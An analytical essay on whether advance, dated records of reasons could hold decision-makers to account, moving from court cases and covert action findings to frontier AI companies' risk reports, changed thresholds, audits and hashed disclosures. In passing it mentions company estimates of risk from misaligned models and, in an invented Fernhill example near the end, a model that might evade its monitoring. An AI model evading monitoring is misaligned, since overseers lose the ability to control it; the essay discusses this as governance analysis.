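Google's internal chat program deleted one-to-one conversations after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. When Epic Games sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google had a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence, but it let employees decide which chats to save. After a hearing, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that employees had discussed sensitive subjects in chats they knew would disappear. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described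 this as a willful failure to preserve "relevant, substantive business communications". Donato let the jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic in December 2023.

Two other judges criticized Google but did not penalize it for the chats. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He wrote that it had trained its employees rather effectively not to create "bad" evidence. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, she found that its disregard of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable", but saw no need for sanctions because the government had won anyway.

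Deleting office chat can be innocent, and people may think more freely when they don't expect a lawyer to quote them. But a duty to preserve evidence covers only what employees happen to write, so they can avoid it by writing nothing. That doesn't work when they must produce a record before acting. Researchers who don't register a trial cannot publish it in the leading journals, and an agency that gives no reason for a decision has none to defend in court. The rule on findings has the same advantage, because officials may not spend money on a covert action until a finding exists.

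Even a rule of that kind guarantees only an official statement of reasons. Ross's memorandum gave a reason, as required, but only internal material that nobody had written for a court showed that the reason was contrived. An official who studied that case might conclude that Ross's staff had put too much in writing.

### Five conditions for a record that works

An advance record changed what people could successfully claim in the census and DACA cases, and probably in the heart trials. Five conditions were broadly present each time.

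Duke's memorandum was public from September 2017, so its date was fixed and nobody could claim that it had included Nielsen's policy reasons. A fixed date helps less when there are several records to choose from. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

The advance records were specific enough for a later account to contradict them. Vague records often can't be checked at all. The 2024 study of digestive and liver trials excluded 27 registered trials from its comparison because their primary outcomes were too imprecise to match.

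Safe custody meant that the author could not withhold the record or quietly alter it. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of an entry. One article in *Annals* promised readers the trial's protocol on request, but when the COMPare team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. Poindexter could simply destroy the December finding, because he held the only signed copy.

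An independent checker had access to the records, time to read them and a reason to do so. The plaintiffs in the census case went through thousands of pages because they wanted to win, so an opponent may be a better checker than a neutral reader with other work to do. Medical editors had the expertise, but they were judging articles they had already chosen to publish.

Finally, a mismatch had a consequence in court. Ross and Nielsen both lost, while nearly all of the 58 trials that COMPare criticized stayed uncorrected. The consequence did not have to be severe, since the Supreme Court only asked Ross for a better explanation.

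These conditions come from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested them by removing one at a time. They can also conflict. A harsher penalty gives people more reason to keep required records accurate, but also to avoid putting anything else in writing.

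## What AI companies write down about their own decisions

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, make many of their most important decisions in private, including whether to train a stronger model, let their own staff use it, or sell it. No law requires a chief executive to sign anything like a finding before each of these decisions. As of December 2026, the reasons for them are spread across voluntary company policies, reports that new laws require, and internal documents disclosed in lawsuits.

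### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to explain regularly why it is carrying on. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models Anthropic sells to the public, and some that only employees use, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. It must assess the danger that these models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, sabotage the company's own work, or speed up AI research beyond anyone's control.

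The company must then make a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The statute on findings does not require this of a president. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its current deployments outweighed the risks it had identified, but acknowledged that this could change as its systems improved, according to Webull. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Because the earlier estimate was public and dated, Anthropic could not quietly present "low" as its original estimate.

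A Risk Report usually comes after the decision to release a model, so it mainly gives reasons for continuing. Anthropic does not publish one with each release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a public model significantly more capable than any it has analyzed.

Employees draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose members of the board. Passing on the criticism is an advantage over a covert action finding, which can reach Congress without the doubts of the president's own analysts.

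The board and the Trust have to approve a report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a company adds little danger because its competitors' models are already dangerous. This check is sensible because the argument is convenient for the company, but it also gives executives a reason to argue that the absolute risk is low, since they can approve that conclusion themselves.

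Anthropic must share the full text with at least 200 employees, so nobody could destroy it as Poindexter destroyed the December finding. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. They now receive a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

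### Explaining internal models afterwards

A company can run serious risks with a model it never sells, because its researchers may use that model to build the next one. The August report covered a system that Anthropic called Model 2 and had no plan to release. It appeared more powerful than Mythos, then the company's top model.

If Anthropic starts using a much riskier internal model between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is riskier. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still appears "reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". Both documents can come after the deployment. The 30 days run from the company's determination rather than the first day of use, so a slow assessment also delays the analysis.

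Retroactive covert action findings are illegal, but Anthropic can wait until it knows how an internal deployment went before publishing any explanation of it. A retrospective explanation is useful if readers can also see what the company thought beforehand. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section on its review process before internal deployment, so earlier records may well exist, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish them.

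### Outside readers and redactions

The policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would keep a reader from judging the conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling, in the pace of progress. Anthropic itself decides whether that has happened. The Trust can request a review at any time, but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

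Anthropic has gone further than these rules require by showing its reports to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models. In a review of the first Risk Report, from February, METR (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR published both its original review and an update based on expected changes to the report, so readers can see what changed in response to the criticism.

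A second review, in October, covered the August report's section on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their text. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers less confident in their position might have softened their conclusions in advance. In a compulsory review, Anthropic's policy would let reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

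METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between August and October, it saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

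The redactions made Anthropic sound more certain than it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions of the August report. In the public one, Anthropic reported that its research had sped up significantly thanks to AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed that it left out the company's doubt about whether the factor had reached 2. That question is close to the one in Anthropic's own threshold, which also refers to a doubling.

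Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible, and a reader worried about a race between AI companies might want them kept secret. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same explanation. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It could at least tell them which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, whereas members of the Gang of Eight can't tell the public even that about a finding.

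### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

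Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had made this argument before 2026. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had said that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, which is good evidence that the reason was sincere. But the footnote only allowed an exception that depended on a competitor's actions, and Anthropic dropped the rule itself while saying that no competitor had yet created the problem.

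A skeptic might also suspect from the timing that Anthropic loosened its commitments because they were about to become burdensome. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The public record doesn't prove this motive. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, but would not by itself have forced a pause.

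*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, argued that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who had joined Anthropic because of the promise to pause, for example, could not get those years back. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, similarly listed the change among several reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied publicly, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's defense of the change as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier, and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for California's AI law.

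Anthropic's two defenses, pressure from competitors and a need for flexibility, are compatible, but only the first could easily be shown to be false. If Anthropic gave up its promise because of competitors, it should be willing to slow down when it is well ahead of them. It has committed in writing to do this. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An outsider could one day compare that commitment with what the company did. The need for flexibility is harder to test because it is consistent with almost anything Anthropic might do, and in April the company added a reminder that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

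The dated versions of the policy, many with the changes marked, are still on Anthropic's website. They show that the promise existed and when it ended, so critics could make their case without a leak or a subpoena. The record didn't hold Anthropic to its promise, because the board could change the policy and the company risked mainly its reputation.

### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic has also changed its definitions of a dangerous model, sometimes shortly before reporting on whether its models met them. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In May 2026 the company changed the threshold to require AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic said that its models might significantly help people trying to make such weapons but did not meet the new threshold, The Next Web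 reported.

In July, five weeks before that report, Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model no longer meets the "dramatic acceleration" test if the overall pace of AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue without speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

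Anthropic announced these changes with dates and reasons, unlike most of the trial authors whom Goldacre and colleagues checked. The new definitions may also be better, and the company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a disclosed change can still be self-serving, and these made it easier to report that a line had not been crossed. An earlier change raises the same doubt. On May 14, 2025, eight days before its next security standard took effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard had to stop. Its stated reason was that insiders did not matter much to the threats the standard addressed.

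Anthropic has done better with some of its safety goals. In February 2026 it set a target of becoming, by January 1, 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its filters against biological and chemical weapons as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. It recorded "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording next to the result, a success in October. Anthropic graded itself, but it had stated a deadline, a test and a forecast before it knew the result.

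### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to a finding in its timing. Before OpenAI releases a model with dangerous capabilities, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision.

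The reports explain why the safeguards are sufficient, but that doesn't fully explain why OpenAI wants to release the model. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish a comparison of risks and benefits like Anthropic's. Outsiders usually see a summary of the tests in a document released with the model. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but says it will publicly acknowledge doing so. That would create a dated record of its reason when it made the change.

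Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that reaches a critical capability level. It extended the practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, so on this point its policy calls for reasons earlier than Anthropic's publication rules do. But people inside Google judge the argument, and outsiders must depend on the company's public reports about its models.

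### Records that governments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require frontier developers to write down their approach to catastrophic risk. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

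This legal duty to justify changes probably does not cover the change Anthropic made to its voluntary policy in February, because Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate compliance framework. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Calvin criticized the framework as a weaker substitute with no binding provisions on internal deployments, while Amodei defended it as another necessary source of flexibility.

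SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The larger companies must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they need not explain why they chose to release the model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If they redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. During that time they may not destroy the text, as Poindexter destroyed a signed finding, but the company holds the only full copy. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

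New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After late amendments, it largely follows California's approach and requires the largest developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline leaves a company less time to settle on a convenient explanation, but an incident report records what went wrong and may reveal little about why executives approved the model.

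The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most direct requirement that companies give reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each model that might pose a systemic risk, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe how the company decided to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the AI Office receives the report in confidence, and the public may see at most a summary.

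| Record | Does it precede the decision? | Who can see it in full? | Does it give reasons for going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | It precedes later plans, but usually not the release of the models it covers | Executives, the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees | Yes |
| Anthropic's account of internal deployments between reports | No | The same people | Yes, with the benefit of hindsight |
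| OpenAI's capability and safeguard reports | Yes | Internal reviewers and executives, with access for the board | Mainly why the safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind's safety case | Yes, for the launches and internal uses it covers | Internal reviewers | Why the risk is acceptable |
| California's public model report | It must appear by the day of release | The company, if it redacts anything | Not required |
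| California's internal-use summary | Not necessarily | The company and the state | Not required |
| The EU's Model Report | It is due by the time the model goes on the market | The company and the AI Office | Yes, and when those reasons would fail |

### Greg Brockman's journal

The frankest record of an AI company's reasoning that has become public so far is a private journal kept by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Nobody required him to keep it. He wrote it in 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether their nonprofit should become, or create, a for-profit company. Elon Musk, another co-founder and an early donor, later sued OpenAI, claiming that its leaders had misled him about their commitment to the nonprofit.

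In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the main claims before trial, and cited Brockman's journal among her reasons for leaving the question to a jury. In November 2017 Brockman had written that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were turning it into a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". A benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The judge decided that a jury could reasonably conclude from the evidence that someone had lied, but she did not rule that anyone had.

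OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively, and it published longer passages. It said Musk had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, and that the talks broke down because the others would not give him control. On this account, Brockman was worrying in the journal about how to treat Musk fairly. That is a reasonable reading of some entries, since people often argue with themselves in a journal and do not act on every thought.

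The suit failed in May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late, so the trial did not settle what the founders had intended. The journal, like Reagan's diary, let outsiders compare a private account with the public one, which gives executives who followed the case a good reason not to keep a journal.

### A review without a report

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Its main public reason was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened.

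In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review's findings. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. In their view, Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board expressed full confidence in him, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, later cited the review when two former directors criticized Altman in public.

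The New Yorker later reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report. If so, OpenAI cannot prove that its summary was accurate, because nobody can check it against the lawyers' own findings. Even a future board would have to ask the people who heard them. Lawyers often deliver sensitive conclusions orally because a written report might become evidence in a lawsuit, so the lack of one does not show that the summary was wrong.

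At least one director did record his reasons beforehand. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had set out his complaints in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, and had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. The board's first public explanation was one sentence about candor. Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, gave a much fuller account in May 2024, including a complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. By then Altman was back in charge and she had left the board. Her reasons may have been the ones she had the previous November, but the board's public statement was too short to check them against.

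## Whether a findings rule would work for AI companies

OpenAI's board would be easier to judge if it had filed a full statement of its reasons before it fired Altman. A findings rule would require similar statements from AI companies. Before certain decisions took effect, a named executive would have to sign and date the company's reasons and give them to a few readers, who could check later explanations against them.

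Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed findings for AI companies. The nearest proposal, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023), concerns the government's own AI. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, suggested requiring the president to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk system, such as one that could start an armed conflict by itself. The document would briefly describe the system, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that its use was lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. Congressional committees would learn of the determination soon afterwards.

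Deeks mainly wants presidents to think carefully and take responsibility. Holding them to their reasons later is a different aim, and the proposed document would need no forecast that could turn out to be wrong. To achieve that aim at a private company, a findings rule depends on five premises:

1. Some company decisions rest on information that the company cannot safely publish.
2. The people deciding can write down their reasons before they know the outcome.
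3. Someone can keep the record safe from its author.
4. An independent reader will compare it with what the company says later.
5. A mismatch will cost the company something.

These are close to the conditions under which advance records worked in court, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

### Which reasons need to be secret

A document that explains why a model's safeguards are good enough may also show a thief where they are weak. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential, and add that outsiders often need an expert to interpret them.

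But companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, points out that a company can use an unreleased model to automate its own research while "sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes". Executives could call almost anything commercially sensitive. If a rule allowed sealed reasons, a company might seal reasons it now publishes, such as those in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

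A legislature could limit this by sealing passages instead of whole records. The company would immediately disclose what kind of decision it had made, when, and who signed it, and withhold only the parts that would help a thief or a competitor. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, similarly argues that secrecy in government reviews of AI models should protect technical findings but not the existence or outcome of a review. The premise therefore holds, but for fewer reasons than companies would probably like.

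### A decision with no single author

The law makes one person responsible for a covert action, but a company's decision to use a new model internally may have no obvious author or date. Researchers might try an early version while it is still training, a safety team might approve wider use weeks later, and executives might have set the budget the previous year. By the time anyone signed a statement of reasons, the company would already know a lot about how the model behaved.

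This is a serious difficulty, but Congress faced a version of it in 1974. Hughes-Ryan created a clear moment of decision by tying the CIA's spending to a finding. A rule for companies could require an executive to sign a finding before a step that is equally easy to recognize, such as giving more than a handful of employees access to a model above a certain level of capability.

A company could name a senior officer, instead of the chief executive, to sign for each kind of decision, much as Deeks suggested that Cabinet members could sign if asking the president proved too slow. The rule should probably cover only a few decisions a year, because an executive who signs a statement every week will soon stop reading them.

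One signature still cannot show that everyone involved had the same reason for the decision. The head of research may want faster experiments while the finance department wants a product to sell. The signed reason would be the company's official one, and colleagues who knew of other reasons would have to add them.

### Lawyers and lawsuits

OpenAI's deletion of two sets of training data shows how hard it can be to find out later why a company made a decision. According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), an employee downloaded pirated books in 2018, and OpenAI used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The company deleted the datasets in mid-2022. Authors later sued for copyright infringement, and in March 2024 OpenAI's outside lawyers told the authors that the company had deleted the data "due to their non-use". The lawyers repeated this to the court in April.

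In January 2025 an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, but would not answer further questions about it. That June the company withdrew its two earlier statements and replaced them with versions that no longer mentioned non-use. By the end of July it was telling the authors that it did not believe any reasons fell outside attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice.

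A magistrate judge ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had forfeited the privilege, partly by changing its position so often. Judge Sidney Stein overturned that ruling in February 2026, holding that the remark about non-use had revealed no legal advice and so had not forfeited the privilege. The remark may well have been true, but OpenAI made it almost two years after the deletion and then withdrew it, and the authors cannot compare it with what the company's employees and lawyers wrote to each other in 2022.

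Stein also left room for a findings rule. The privilege protects legal advice, and a plain business reason such as non-use is not legal advice. A law could therefore require executives to record their business reasons in a document separate from the lawyers' opinions.

Executives would still worry about who might read a written finding. *The OpenAI trial and the end of 'informal' communications* (Rubinowitz, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, ranks Greg Brockman's journal as the most important evidence in Elon Musk's case, ahead of any contract or board resolution. In March 2026 a judge in a separate case ordered OpenAI to give parts of the journal to newspapers and authors suing over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Brockman could hardly have foreseen in 2017 that publishers would read the entries.

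A president who signs a classified finding has little to fear from private plaintiffs, but an AI company executive would have to write with every future plaintiff in mind. The executive would probably write something so bland that no one could use it against the company.

One response is to put the whole record under privilege, as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* proposes. A former Google DeepMind employee drafted the framework with Google in mind. Under it, a seven-member internal body would issue findings on whether contracts complied with two standards, one on the use of force and one on profiling people. Unlike findings under the covert action statute, these would record reviewers' judgments rather than a decision-maker's reasons. A representative of the company's general counsel would attend so that plaintiffs could not obtain the findings, though the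 company could choose to show them to a court.

That would help the company more than anyone trying to check its story, because the company could reveal the flattering records and withhold the rest. It may also fail legally. Stein quotes an appeals court's rule that a party cannot rely on privileged communications in its defense and then withhold the underlying communications from its opponent.

A better compromise might be to keep signed reasons out of civil lawsuits until a fixed disclosure date. Executives could then write more freely, and injured people would still get the evidence, though later. The rule would also have to require specific contents, because executives may still prefer to write vague reasons even when the lawsuits are delayed.

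### Custody, hashes and disclosure dates

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) considers how to prove when someone wrote a digital file. It starts with a "digital safety-deposit box", an outside service that records when a document arrives and keeps a copy. An AI company could deposit its reasons with a government office, an auditor or a law firm. If Poindexter had been required to deposit the December finding this way, a copy would have survived when he tore up the original.

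Haber and Stornetta warned that someone could intercept a document on its way to the custodian, that the custodian could read or lose it, and that a dishonest custodian could help the author falsify its date. A custodian holding AI companies' most sensitive reasons for secret decisions would also attract spies.

Their solution to the privacy problem was to publish a cryptographic hash of the record. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to find two texts that give the same string. The company publishes the hash on the day of the decision and keeps the record private. When it releases the record years later, anyone can hash it again and check that the result matches the published string. The company should add a long random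 string to the record before hashing it, since a competitor could otherwise hash likely wordings until one matched.

The method depends on a hash function for which nobody can make two documents with the same hash. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) used a PlayStation 3 and a known flaw in the hash function MD5 to make twelve documents that had the same hash but named different people as the next president, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. In November 2007 they published the hash and said it came from a document that correctly named the winner. They did this to persuade people to stop using MD5. A company using a flawed hash function could likewise prepare several different reasons for a decision, all with the same hash, and later reveal whichever one suited it.

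Even with a sound hash function, a company could publish twelve hashes for one decision and later reveal only the most convenient record. To prevent this, the rule would have to allow only one numbered record per decision and require the company to reveal all of them eventually.

The date also has to come from someone else. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that proving a document existed before a given moment requires an event based on the document that others can observe, such as a notice in a newspaper. Haber and Stornetta also proposed linking each time-stamp to the ones before and after it, so that a service could not easily insert a false one. But *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* showed that a user who colluded with the service could still backdate a document under their scheme, so wide publication is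 safer than trusting one service.

Anthropic (2026) already publishes hashes for software flaws, but not for its decisions. By November 2 its public ledger contained 7,349 entries, each with a hash that commits the company to the details of a flaw it had reported or planned to report. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with their hashes, which is a good defense against quietly dropping inconvenient ones. However, the listed date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. For a record of reasons, outsiders should trust only the date when they could first have seen the hash.

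A hash cannot replace a custodian, because nobody can reconstruct the text from it. If a company published a hash and then lost or destroyed the record, the public would know that a record was missing but not what it said. With a custodian keeping a copy, the text would survive, and people could use the hash to check that the custodian had not altered it.

Colleagues who disagreed with a decision, or thought the official reason was false, could also record their dissent in a signed note before the decision took effect. A second account from the same day would make it harder to revise the official reason later. But the absence of a note does not prove that everyone agreed, since people who fear for their jobs may not write one. Under the framework for government AI contracts, employees of AI companies would also learn once a year how often leaders had overridden the reviewers, which would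 reveal that disagreements had occurred without exposing each argument.

The company should set the disclosure date when it signs the finding, so that it cannot wait for a flattering moment to publish. Three years might be long enough for most commercial secrets to lose their value. A fixed date ensures that outsiders eventually read the finding, though the person who signed it may have left the company by then.

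None of these safeguards can establish that the stated reason was the real one. An executive who wanted to beat a competitor could write that the purpose was safety research, deposit the statement, publish its hash, release it on time, and pass every check. Haber and Stornetta made a narrower version of this point, that a time-stamp is only evidence that nobody backdated the document. A reader would have to compare the record with other evidence from the time and with what the company did next to test whether the reason was sincere.

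### Who would do the comparing

A president cannot choose the Gang of Eight, and half of its members come from the other party. AI companies usually choose their outside reviewers, agree on terms with them and decide whether to invite them back. These reviewers have much less reason to embarrass the company than the plaintiffs in the census case had to embarrass Wilbur Ross.

Brundage and colleagues want these reviewers to work more like financial auditors. The reviewers would disclose any financial ties to the company and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient reviewer. They would have to wait before moving between jobs in industry and auditing. They could interview staff and read records of how the company makes decisions, and the board would receive their unredacted report.

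The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of January 2026 at the first level and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth was yet feasible.

Auditors could probably start checking public statements against sealed records now, because this is much easier than testing a model. They could not yet rule out that a company had prepared a presentable record and acted for a different reason.

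Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, would give much of the work to an audit department inside the company that reports directly to the board. They sort the evidence into four kinds:

- structural, such as organization charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as written procedures and system documentation
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
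- technical, such as system logs and the models themselves

With tiered access, the company's chief auditor could see the most sensitive material while outside specialists saw less. Gomez and colleagues think auditors should have unrestricted access to structural information because it is essential and carries little security risk. A signed statement of reasons would often be more sensitive than board minutes, but far less dangerous to share than a model.

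Auditors would need interviews and internal messages as well as the statement, because these show how people behave in practice. With the statement alone, they could confirm only that a suitable document exists. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who cannot see enough should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

Inside auditors may not seem independent of their company, and outside auditors may be lenient because they want to be hired again. A regulator could reduce both problems by appointing the reviewer and requiring a short public verdict on whether each major explanation matched the record, added to it or replaced it. These verdicts would reveal almost no secret information.

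### An invented example

The company and events in this example are made up. On March 1, Fernhill lets 300 researchers use an unreleased model to design and run AI experiments. That morning its chief executive signs a record with four parts:

- **Reason:** a competitor will probably have an equally capable model soon, and Fernhill wants its next model ready before then.
- **Forecast:** there is a 70 percent chance that a competitor will release a model matching this one on a named test by September 1.
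- **Condition for stopping:** Fernhill will suspend internal use within a day if the model evades its monitoring even once.
- **Review date:** on September 1 the chief executive must either end the internal use or sign a new record.

No competitor matches the model until December, and nobody catches it evading its monitoring. Fernhill keeps using it after September 1, but the chief executive forgets to sign anything new.

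A year after the decision, the chief executive explains it three times. The chief executive first tells the board that Fernhill expected a competitor to catch up and wanted its next model ready first. The chief executive then tells a magazine the same thing, but adds that Fernhill wanted the model to find security flaws in the company's software. Finally, the chief executive tells a legislative committee that competitors had nothing to do with the decision, and that internal use was the safest way to learn about the model's dangers before release.

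Now suppose that Fernhill had instead signed a vaguer record: "We will use the model internally to advance our mission and maintain our position at the frontier, with appropriate safeguards and regular review." A reviewer would score the three explanations like this:

| Explanation | Score against the precise record | Score against the vague record |
|---|---|---|
| To the board: competitors were catching up | Matches | Passes as "position at the frontier" |
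| To the magazine: competitors, and security flaws | The first part matches; the second is unsupported unless other papers from before March 1 confirm it | Passes as "position at the frontier" and "appropriate safeguards" |
| To the committee: learning about dangers, not competition | Replaces the recorded reason | Passes as "advance our mission" |

The reviewer should not treat the addition about security as a lie. People often have more than one reason, and a project plan from February could show that this one was genuine. The explanation to the committee is harder to defend, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. The chief executive may have misremembered, or may be telling the truth now after signing a record in March that gave a false reason. The company would have to explain why the chief executive signed that record.

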